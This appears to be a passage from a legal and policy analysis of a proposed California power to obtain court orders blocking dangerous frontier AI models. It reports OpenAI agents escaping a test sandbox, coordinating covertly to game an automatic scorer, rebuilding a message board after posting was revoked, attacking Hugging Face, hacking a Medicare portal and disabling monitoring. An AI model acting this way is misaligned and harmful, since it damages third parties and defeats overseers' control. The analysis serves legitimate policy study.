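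One remedy would be to require evaluators to send the attorney general a signed statement at fixed intervals, whether or not they had found anything. A missing statement would then be a warning, and an evaluator could lose its license for a false one. Another remedy would be to assign two evaluators to each of the most capable models, if the state could find enough evaluators.

### Acting without an evaluator's report

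The press accounts leave open whether the attorney general could go to court if no evaluator had reported a danger. Rozen quotes a sentence from the letter that begins "When a review finds a model poses a serious risk", which might make a review a requirement or only describe the usual case. In her own summary, she writes that officials could seek orders against models that pose a serious risk, and she doesn't mention evaluators. Stanciuc starts her account of the process with an evaluator's report and doesn't address what would happen if the attorney general learned of the danger from an employee, an incident report or an investigation.

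Developers have good reasons to want a precondition, since it would stop an attorney general from going after a company for political reasons or on a hunch. But the court order would then depend on the evaluation system working. If the evaluator missed the danger, lost its access or kept quiet, the attorney general could not use the new power, even with a whistleblower's documents.

As a compromise, a bill could let the attorney general order a new evaluation by a different evaluator when credible evidence came from elsewhere. The attorney general could go straight to court if the company refused access or the danger was too urgent to wait for an evaluation. The company would still have the protection of an outside opinion in most cases.

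Anthropic's federal draft gives the evaluator's report a smaller role. Hashim explains that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a court, separate from any evaluator's findings. If California copied this approach, an evaluator's warning would only start the attorney general's work. The office would need its own technical experts, or money to hire them quickly.

California's attorney general can already sue under other laws without an evaluator's report, as Bonta did after the attack on Hugging Face. But to stop a model before it had hurt anyone, an attorney general without such a report would probably need an employee to come forward.

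## How dangerous a model would have to be

No matter who reports the danger, the attorney general has to decide whether the model is dangerous enough to justify going to court. News reports on Anthropic's letter give two tests. One is "serious risk," which reporters quoted, and the other is a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, which they only paraphrased. Stanciuc gives no figures for either.

The damage and casualty thresholds that the press has linked to Anthropic come from its draft federal bill. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the federal government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The model would also have to threaten to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape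 from its developer's control.

Anthropic took this threshold from California law, according to a statement by Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk, so a California bill would probably use them too. However, Stanciuc does not report that Anthropic asked Newsom for them.

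Anthropic (2026) used another phrase in its June framework, under which a government agency could act against models that "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with their safeguards working. Anthropic recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53.

| Test | Size of harm | Probability | Cause | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Newsom, as quoted | Not stated | "Serious risk" | Not stated | Not stated |
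| Letter to Newsom, as paraphrased | Catastrophic | "Risk" | Not stated | Near-term |
| SB 53 | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Foreseeable and material | Weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; loss of control | No limit |
| June framework | Catastrophic, in line with SB 53 | Significant, after safeguards | Biological weapons; hacking; loss of control; automated research | No limit |
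| Draft federal bill | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Imminent |

Legislators wrote SB 53's definition to determine what companies must disclose. If it is too broad for that purpose, a company writes a few unnecessary pages. In a court case over a blocked model, lawyers for both sides would argue over the definition's exact wording.

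### The size of the harm

The definition the California Legislature adopted counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an accident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would be large enough. The model does not have to be the only cause. If terrorists combined its advice with their own training and equipment to release a virus, the deaths would count as long as the model had contributed materially to them.

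All the harm has to arise from a single incident. If an AI agent running an online shop unsupervised cheated two million customers out of $1,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but the developer would argue that there had been two million small incidents. The $1 billion also has to be property damage or loss of property. A cyberattack that destroyed hospitals' records might qualify, since the law includes intangible property. If the attack only closed the hospitals for a week, much of the cost would be lost income, and a judge might not count that.

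TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocked the federal draft by remarking that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be a problem. This objection applies to any fixed threshold, but it is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A model that helps a novice make a contagious new virus is clearly dangerous enough to block, even though nobody can predict whether the virus would kill 49 people or 49,000. But a cyberattack could plausibly do $300 million in damage, which is below the threshold, and many people would want the state to prevent it.

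Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, describes the thresholds as a compromise between industry and people worried about AI. He thinks the objections to them were always valid, and that the attack on Hugging Face has strengthened the critics' position. Cimino conceded that it was "still probably time to re-evaluate thresholds", at least for the federal bill.

### The probability

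None of the tests gives a percentage. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk", and "material" could mean anything from "not negligible" to "likely".

The choice matters most for unlikely disasters. One model might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of enabling a pandemic that kills a million people, while another has an even chance of carrying out a cyberattack that seriously injures 60. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths for the first model and 30 serious injuries for the second. A judge who took "material" to mean "likely" would block only the second. A bill could prevent this by telling judges to accept a lower probability when the possible harm is greater. This is separate from how convincingly the attorney general must prove that probability.

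The word "foreseeable" would probably make less difference. It excludes dangers that nobody could reasonably have predicted, but the company could hardly call a danger unforeseeable once an evaluator has described it to the attorney general.

Safeguards complicate the estimate because, under the June framework, an agency would consider the risk that remains after them. If a company's filters stop 99.9% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and someone makes a thousand independent attempts, one will get through on average. So filters that a company could accurately call very good could still leave a serious risk.

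SB 53's definition also covers risks from storing a model. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, so a model with excellent filters but poorly protected weights could pose a catastrophic risk before its release.

### The cause

Under SB 53, the harm must come from an incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
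- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The federal draft appears narrower than SB 53 on weapons, since the press accounts mention only biological ones. It may be broader on cyberattacks. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the accounts mention no such limit in the federal draft. If a criminal directed a model step by step in an attack on the electricity grid, the attack might fall outside SB 53's definition even if the model did most of the technical work.

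Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's June proposals, says that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. A person could do enormous damage with such a model while supervising it closely. A California bill that copied SB 53's list would do little about this danger.

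Anthropic's framework also covered automated research that could make the other dangers worse. SB 53 does not list such research as a cause, and it is not among the reported grounds for blocking a model under the federal draft, although Hashim says the draft has other provisions on it. If a company's models were rapidly designing more capable successors, California's attorney general would have to link that work to one of the causes listed in SB 53, probably loss of control.

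SB 53 excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models. A company could defend its chatbot by pointing to a published textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot. Otherwise, developers could use their competitors' carelessness as an excuse. Lawful activity of the federal government is also exempt.

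### How soon the harm would have to come

In the hypothetical virus case, the evaluator discovers the danger in May and the company plans to release the model on 15 September. Most of the danger to the public is therefore four months away, unless someone steals the weights. SB 53's definition has no time limit, so it would cover the risk in May. A judge applying a "near-term" test might make the attorney general wait until August, and an "imminent" test might delay the case until the second week of September.

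Even then the company could argue that nothing was imminent, because a terrorist would need months to obtain materials and learn the laboratory work. The attorney general would reply that the hazard was immediate, just as a cracked dam is an immediate danger to the town below even if it may hold for another year. A bill should make clear which reading of "imminent" applies. The federal draft offers one clue, since TechSpot reports that evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk, which would make little sense if "imminent" meant within a day or two.

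Cimino compared the power Anthropic wants with existing emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals. Under section 13 of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Act, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone immediately, or before ordinary enforcement procedures could remove it. By that definition, a disaster expected in 18 months would be imminent if an ordinary lawsuit over the model took two years. Anthropic's comparison therefore supports a much broader test than the word "imminent" suggests.

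Under Anthropic's June framework, the agency could block a model that posed a significant risk, even if the risk was not imminent. Imminence only justified acting faster.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' usual refusals and left off the filters it uses in its products to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied them with software packages, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine that was online.

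METR (2026), investigating with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the investigators concluded the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had first thought the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but the investigators concluded that they could already produce them.

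The damage was limited. The Record reported that Hugging Face found the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

There were warning signs before the main attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI discovered the agents' messages in early July and revoked their ability to post after an internal security incident on 4 July. The agents then built another message board by creating directories whose names were the messages. The main attack began on 8 July, and OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

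If an evaluator inside OpenAI had learned of the messages over the weekend of 4 July and called the attorney general on Monday morning, the state would have had two days to prevent the attack. The evaluator could reasonably have reported a "serious risk", because agents with expert hacking skills and weakened safeguards had been coordinating in secret, and OpenAI had already had one security incident.

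SB 53's definition would have been harder to meet. The danger involved two of the causes it lists, unsupervised cyberattacks and loss of control, but the attorney general would also have needed to show a material risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. He could have argued that agents like these, once online, might break into a hospital or corrupt software that thousands of companies use. OpenAI would have answered that the agents were solving test problems in a closed environment, and it would probably have won, given what people knew that Monday.

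A test of near-term catastrophic harm would have raised the same problem of scale, and so would the federal draft. The attack was imminent, but nobody could have proved it. The June framework also fits the case badly because it lets an agency act on the risk from models "as deployed", and the prototype was in an internal test.

By late July the attorney general would have had far better evidence. But OpenAI had by then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, so it would have been hard to call the prototype an imminent danger. An imminence test could therefore have failed before the attack for lack of proof, and afterward because OpenAI had deactivated the model. California's lawsuit over the attack relies on other laws.

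### The breach of the Medicare portal

A month before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, SBS News, 2026).

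This incident would not have met any test that requires catastrophic harm. Even someone who had predicted the breach exactly would not have expected breaking into a statistics portal to cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It might have met the "serious risk" test if an evaluator had noticed beforehand that the model would break into computer systems to finish an ordinary research task. But a judge would probably have thought blocking the whole model for that was excessive.

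The breach would have been most useful as evidence of what OpenAI's agents might do next. In early July, it would have helped the attorney general answer the argument that the agents were only solving test problems, since one of them had just hacked a foreign government. But the public learned of it only in September, because OpenAI took months to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). A test based on catastrophic risk works much better if officials hear about small incidents quickly, because a series of them can make a large one foreseeable.

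### Dangers that build slowly or come without warning

Mowshowitz rejects Cimino's comparison with workplace safety. He thinks officials can weigh the ordinary dangers of factories and chemicals against their benefits, but a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later.

An imminence test is also least suited to irreversible dangers. If a company gradually hands its research over to its models, each new model may be only slightly more capable and slightly harder to supervise than the last. The attorney general couldn't show in any particular month that disaster was imminent. By the time the danger was obvious, the company might be relying on the same models to check its safety work. Theft creates a similar problem, because an order against the developer can't recall a stolen copy, even if the thief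 waits a long time to use it.

Other dangers may give almost no warning. OpenAI had its agents' messages and its own security records, but did not learn that the agents had broken into another company until about a week later. It later admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. An outside evaluator would usually have less information. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

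### The case for a high bar

If evaluators tested 40 models a year, one of which was dangerous, and wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones, they would report about three models, including two safe ones. A judge would catch some of these mistakes, but a lower legal threshold would let the state block more of the safe models.

Blocking a safe model does harm, and may make people less safe. When Hugging Face tried to use frontier models to analyze the attack, the models' safety filters blocked part of the work, The Record reported. The company had to use open-source models instead. A court order against a model that is good at finding software flaws would likewise take it away from the people trying to fix them, possibly while a rival released something just as capable. Under the federal draft, Hashim reports, the court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and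 the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

Officials could also misuse the power. California's attorney general is an elected politician who may want higher office, and Becerra, the next governor, once held the post. A company about to sell shares or launch a product could give in to a private threat before the attorney general files a case. That threat would be more credible if the law used a vague phrase like "serious risk" than if it set a test with numbers and listed causes.

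Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse after the Trump administration's June order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Hashim sees the federal draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. The danger of abuse is real, even though self-protection may well explain the draft. Mowshowitz also takes that danger seriously, and thinks the order damaged relations with American allies. He favors a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court.

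These arguments are much stronger against a long ban than against a short pause. A mistaken order costs a company far less if it lasts a week than if it lasts a year. A short order is also less useful to a politician who wants to punish the company. Cimino himself accepted that the standard must not be so strict that the government can't use the power in a real emergency.

California could therefore return to the approach in Anthropic's June framework and let imminence determine how fast a court acts, but not whether it can act. In the hypothetical case, the attorney general could then go to court in May. That change alone would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, where the main obstacle to a court order was the scale of the foreseeable harm. For such cases, a bill could set a lower threshold for brief, narrow orders, so that a judge could halt a single test for a few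 days on evidence that its agents were escaping their developer's control.

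## Who could go to court, and what a judge could order

Under Anthropic's proposal, the attorney general would decide whether to go to court over a danger that evaluators found. In Stanciuc's account, the attorney general "could" ask a court to pause the model, which suggests that doing so would be optional. If the attorney general didn't act on a warning, the evaluator would have no obvious way to force a case, since California courts rarely order a prosecutor to bring one.

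There are good reasons to leave the attorney general some choice about whether to sue. The evaluator may be wrong, the company may agree to fix the model, and losing a hasty case could make the next one harder to win. But an attorney general could also have bad reasons for holding back. For example, they might not want to sue a large local employer or a company that supplies the state with AI, as Anthropic does. A bill could require the attorney general to decide within a few days and, if they decide not to sue, to explain why confidentially to legislative leaders.

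### From a warning to a restraining order

California's general rules on injunctions would apply unless a bill set its own timetable. In the hypothetical virus case, suppose the evaluator's warning reaches the attorney general on a Monday in May, and the company refuses to cut off its engineers' access to the model. State experts spend two days checking the finding. On Thursday, the state's lawyers file a complaint in superior court, the state's trial court, and apply for a temporary restraining order.

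The California Rules of Court normally require the state to notify the company by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing. If the state does so at 9:30 a.m. on Thursday, a judge could hear both sides on Friday and issue the order that afternoon. The judge can allow shorter notice in exceptional circumstances, and can act without hearing from the company if the state shows under oath that serious harm would occur before the company could be heard and explains why it could not or should not give notice.

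OpenAI faced an application of this kind in April 2026, though it concerned one user's account rather than a whole model. A woman said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass and threaten her, and she wanted OpenAI to cut him off. Her lawyer, Moghaddas (2026), states in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* that she sued on Thursday 9 April, notified OpenAI before 10 that morning and sought a hearing the following Monday. Later that Thursday, OpenAI offered to suspend the account while it reviewed the matter, but it did not commit to warning other possible victims.

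A company may therefore make some concessions before a judge has ruled, though it would presumably fight much harder over its newest model than over one account. The woman also asked for expedited discovery, which would make the other side hand over evidence sooner than usual. That could help an attorney general, given how little Bonta says he got from OpenAI by subpoena.

A restraining order lasts only a short time. If a judge grants one without the full notice required for an ordinary motion, section 527 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires a further hearing within 15 days, or within 22 for good cause. The company can ask for more time to prepare, but the order then stays in force until the postponed hearing.

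At that hearing the judge decides whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which usually lasts until the end of the trial. The trial may be more than a year away, and developers often replace their models within months, so a preliminary injunction could outlast the model's commercial life. The trial might then matter very little. If the state won at trial, the judge could issue a final injunction with no end date. Anthropic's word, "block", could cover any of these orders, while "pause", the word in the press account, suggests a temporary one.

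The company could return to court at any stage. A judge may modify or dissolve an injunction when the facts change, so a company that had repaired its safeguards could ask to release the model.

The state could also skip the restraining order and ask for a preliminary injunction on ordinary notice, which is at least 16 court days, or a little over three weeks. In the hypothetical case, that would be quick enough to stop a release planned for September but too slow for the engineers' use of the model, which is already under way in May.

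### Appeals and contempt

The company could appeal a preliminary injunction without waiting for the trial. A restraining order would normally expire before an appeal court could hear an ordinary appeal, so the company would have to ask for emergency relief instead.

In California, whether the injunction stays in force during the appeal depends on whether it forbids an act or compels one. An order forbidding the September release normally binds the company throughout its appeal. But if the order compels the company to change the existing situation, such as by deleting the model's weights, an appeal normally suspends it automatically.

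This could cause trouble if a court ordered the company to withdraw the model after launch. The state would argue that the order only forbids the company to keep selling a dangerous product, while the company would argue that it compels a withdrawal. If the company were right, the model could stay on sale for months during the appeal. Legislators could settle this in one sentence, as they did in SB 53 for orders that protect whistleblowers.

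Ordinary penalties for contempt are small for the hypothetical company, which has annual revenue of $2 billion, or about $5.5 million a day. A California judge can impose a fine of up to $1,000 and up to five days in jail for each act of contempt. Intentionally violating an injunction under the state's unfair competition law carries a civil penalty of up to $6,000, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

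Large companies nearly always obey court orders, because open defiance would frighten investors and customers. A judge can also jail a person who refuses to do what an order requires, for as long as they are able to comply and don't, which an executive might fear far more than a fine. Still, a company that thought it was weeks ahead of its rivals might be tempted to read an order as narrowly as possible. Courts punish contempt only when the order was clear, so its wording would matter a great deal.

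### Stopping a release

An order to stop a release would be the easiest of the reported orders to write. The hypothetical company would cancel its September launch, keep the model out of its apps and its service for software developers, and make sure its cloud partners did not offer it either. A bill would have to settle whether a private preview for 50 chosen customers counts as a release.

An order would also have to cover near-copies, because a company could retrain the model slightly and launch it under another name. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, covered "derivatives" of a model, including unmodified copies, lightly retrained versions and copies combined with other software. An order that used this definition would cover the renamed model, but it would also cover a repaired version, so a judge would need to allow a release once an evaluator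 had confirmed the repair.

Compliance would be fairly easy to check. Anyone can see a public launch, and contracts and billing records would show most private sales. If the state suspected the company of selling the blocked model under a new name, evaluators inside the company could compare the two models' weights.

### Stopping internal use

To obey an order against internal use, the company would have to revoke its employees' and software agents' access, shut down the running copies and lock the weights away. OpenAI took similar steps with its research prototype after the attack on Hugging Face. Engineers could go back to an older model, which would slow them down but not close the company.

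A court order would probably have to allow some use of the model, because nobody can test a repair without running it. SB 1047 restricted the use of dangerous models but exempted use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so the same exemption in a court order could allow the most dangerous activity. A judge could instead approve particular tests, on machines with no route to the internet and with an outside evaluator watching.

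Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had obeyed the order. A judge could demand sworn statements and access logs, and evaluators already working on site could check directly. But logs are weak evidence if the model can tamper with them. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own discovery that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Records of the company's chip activity would help if the company kept them on a separate system. Even then, a large developer runs many models on the same chips, so heavy activity would not show which model was running.

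### Stopping further work

"Further work" is vague enough that a judge might halt a training run, forbid any change to the finished model, or stop the company from building a successor. Read literally, an order against all further work would also prevent engineers from fixing the safeguards, and the danger would remain for as long as the company kept the weights.

A narrower order could require the company to stop training, keep a secure copy of the model as it stood, and make no changes except repairs an evaluator had agreed to. It could also bar the company from training other models on the blocked model's output, because that training would pass on some of the blocked model's abilities.

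Large training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so employees, cloud providers and evaluators would probably notice one. Small changes are much harder to detect. The researchers would also still know how they had built the model. The order might not cover a new model they built using the same methods, and if it did, the judge would in effect be supervising the company's whole research program.

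Despite these difficulties, a bill that did not cover internal use of a model or further work on it would fail to address some of the worst risks. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so an order against its release would have had no effect.

### Models that customers already have

Most customers use a frontier model over the internet, on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer could cut them off within hours of an order. This would stop new misuse, but it would not stop someone from using weapon instructions they had already saved.

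A sudden cutoff could also do harm if hospitals or power companies depended on the model. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure before shutting down a model. A judge could account for that risk by giving such customers a few days to switch to another model. An injunction binds the developer and anyone who knowingly helps it disobey, but may not bind an independent cloud business that hosts a copy of the model under its own contract. The attorney general might have to sue that business too.

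If the weights are public, a judge can do much less. The judge could order the developer to take down its download page and stop issuing updates, but thousands of people might already have copies, many of them abroad. The legislators who passed SB 1047 accepted this limit by defining a "full shutdown" to cover only training and the copies that a developer controlled.

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state is suing two Florida organizations and three named individuals under its law on computer files for making guns on 3D printers. Even if the state wins, people who have already downloaded a file will still have it. Open-weight models pose a similar problem, so a court order against one would have to come before its release, when only the developer and its evaluators are likely to know about the danger.

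### Other people who might sue

The press accounts do not mention a right for anyone outside government to seek the new order. Stanciuc names only the attorney general, while Rozen writes of "government officials", which could include others.

California's existing laws let more people sue. District attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. San Francisco's city attorney could therefore sue Anthropic or OpenAI, which are both based in the city, even if the attorney general did nothing. Private people and organizations can also sue, but only if they have lost money or property because of the practice.

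A bill could give one or two city attorneys the same power as the attorney general, in case the attorney general will not act. Opening the new procedure to everyone would be riskier. A company could use it to delay a competitor's launch, and private plaintiffs would want to see evaluators' confidential reports, some of which would describe how to misuse a model.

### The two lawsuits of November 2026

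Two recent lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court, both relying on the Unfair Competition Law, show how far existing law can go. One concerns a single company's conduct, while the other seeks to stop much of an industry.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, writes that the state accuses OpenAI of running dangerous models in a flawed testing environment and failing to control its agents. The state also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

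The state also argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger or disturb a whole community, such as a factory that fouls the air. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, Boone reports. Bonta is also seeking civil penalties, according to Lecher. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since the attack and published detailed technical and independent reports.

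The state can point to a real incident and later ones. According to the complaint, swarms of OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. These events make it easier to argue that the danger will continue. But the state sued four months after the attack, and public nuisance cases can be very slow. One over lead paint in California began in 2000 and ended with a settlement in 2019.

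The nonprofits had sued four days earlier. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. Their request covers all new models, whereas Anthropic, a defendant, had just asked California to let courts block dangerous ones.

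The plaintiffs cite as evidence cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, as well as the companies' own warnings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the complaint, the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

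This case looks much harder to win. No California statute expressly forbids companies from developing superintelligence, so the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that a general law on business practices already does. They must also show that they have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made that easier in 2023, when it accepted that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting resources to fight a practice. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs who obtain a preliminary injunction must usually post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction proves to have been a mistake. The bond for a freeze on five of the world's leading AI companies could be far more than any charity could afford.

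Both cases could in principle lead to an order before anyone suffers further harm. The Unfair Competition Law lets a court stop someone who "proposes to engage" in a banned practice, so the attorney general could already try to block the hypothetical company's September release. But a plaintiff has to identify a banned practice, and the company has published an honest report, followed its own framework and harmed nobody. The attorney general could call the release unfair or a nuisance, but the company would reply that the Legislature considered the dangers of frontier models in SB 53 and chose not to forbid such a release.

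A dedicated statute would remove that argument by making the danger itself a ground for an order. It could also set deadlines for the court and state that orders cover internal use and further work. It could keep orders in force during an appeal and set penalties large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Legislators can introduce such a bill from 7 December, when they return to Sacramento, according to the Lost Coast Outpost.

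### SB 1047 and Anthropic's position in 2024

California nearly adopted such a law two years earlier. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms were mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes committed by a model with little human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity.

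The attorney general could sue over any violation and ask for an injunction. The enforcement clause did not require the state to wait for an injury or to prove that one was imminent. In the hypothetical case, the state could have argued in May that the engineers' use of the model for ordinary work was unlawful, and that a September release would be too.

The attorney general would also have had much better information than under SB 53. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have demanded the auditor's full report.

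Legislators were more cautious about fines. In the version they passed, the main civil penalty applied only when a violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. If that computing power had cost $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

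Anthropic influenced that compromise. In July 2024, when the bill still allowed penalties without any harm or imminent threat, the company wrote to legislators that it did not support the bill as it stood. It argued that the science of AI safety was too young for the state to prescribe safety measures, and that the law should focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. It would still have allowed enforcement before harm occurred, but only when a company failed to adopt, publish or follow a safety plan, when it made materially false statements about its plan, or when there was an imminent catastrophic risk to public safety.

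Legislators narrowed the penalties in August but kept the broader power to seek injunctions. Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone was using them in risky settings.

Anthropic had already accepted in 2024 that the state could act before a catastrophe if the danger was imminent, so the 2026 letter was not a complete reversal. The reported test in its letter to Newsom, a "near-term" risk, may be slightly looser or may mean much the same. The clearer change is in who judges a company's safety. In 2024 Anthropic wanted each company to decide what its safety plan contained, with the state stepping in before harm mainly when a company broke or misrepresented that plan. By October 2026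 it wanted outside evaluators to judge the danger, and their warnings could lead a court to stop a company even if it had fully followed its own plan.

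## What evidence a court would weigh

Under Anthropic's proposal, the attorney general would go to court after an evaluator's finding, but neither Rozen nor Stanciuc reports what standard of proof the state would have to meet. Unless a bill set one, a judge would apply the general law of injunctions, which California courts developed in disputes over things like waste dumps and private airports.

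### The test for a preliminary injunction

A judge deciding on a preliminary injunction has not yet heard the full case, and a mistake in either direction may do irreversible harm. In a 1985 case, the Supreme Court of California described two related questions for the judge: whether there is a reasonable probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, and whether the plaintiff would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it. A plaintiff with a very strong case can get an order on a weaker showing of harm, and vice versa.

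Public bodies get some extra help from the Supreme Court of California's decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). Imperial County had given a company a permit to run a hazardous waste site and later accused it of accepting waste that the permit did not cover. The county's planning director checked two months of deliveries and found that about 66% of the waste came from industries outside the permit. A trial judge ordered the company to stop taking that waste. The company appealed, arguing that the judge should have weighed its losses against the county's.

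The Supreme Court upheld the order. It held that when a law specifically provides for injunctions and a public body will probably prove a violation, the judge should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Legislators who ban an activity and authorize injunctions against it have already decided that it hurts the public. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge must then compare the actual harms. The waste company stood to lose a lot of revenue, but the court did not consider that grave enough, partly because the company could still process the waste its permit allowed.

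A California law on blocking AI models would probably provide for injunctions, so the attorney general could rely on this presumption. How much it helped would depend on what the law prohibited. If the law banned releasing any model that no evaluator had tested, the attorney general could prove that the model was untested and let the judge presume the danger. Under Anthropic's proposal, the danger is the reason for the order, so the attorney general would have to prove it anyway. The presumption would still make it harder for a company to win by pointing to lost sales. A developer that could keep selling its older models would be in much the same position as the waste company, but a start-up with a single product would have a better argument.

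The presumption also covers orders that compel a company to act, according to a note by the law firm Severson, but judges examine those orders more closely. That gives the state another reason to act before a launch instead of asking a judge to undo one.

A temporary restraining order would require evidence about timing. In *People v. Synanon Foundation, Inc.* (1979), a California Court of Appeal case, a district attorney wanted to close a private airport operating without a permit. The trial judge refused an emergency order because the district attorney had not shown that any injury would occur before both sides could be heard. In the hypothetical virus case, the attorney general would therefore need evidence about the next two or three weeks in May, such as signs that someone was trying to steal the model's weights. A release planned for September would not justify an emergency order in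 the spring.

Federal courts use a stricter test, which would apply if Congress gave the federal government a similar power, or if a developer sued in federal court to stop California from using its power. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar off Southern California because it could injure whales. The US Supreme Court ruled that a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order is in the public interest. The justices held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which a lower court had accepted, was not enough.

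In 2024, in *Starbucks v. McKinney*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same strict test to a federal agency because Congress had not clearly told courts to use an easier one. A federal agency therefore cannot count on the kind of presumption that helped Imperial County. A developer seeking an order against California would also have to meet the strict test.

### Certainty and probability

A preliminary injunction requires only a reasonable probability of success. In the Synanon case, the appeal court had asked for a "clear showing", but the Supreme Court of California rejected that standard in 1983, reasoning that it would demand nearly as much proof at an early hearing as at trial. At trial, the attorney general would normally have to prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

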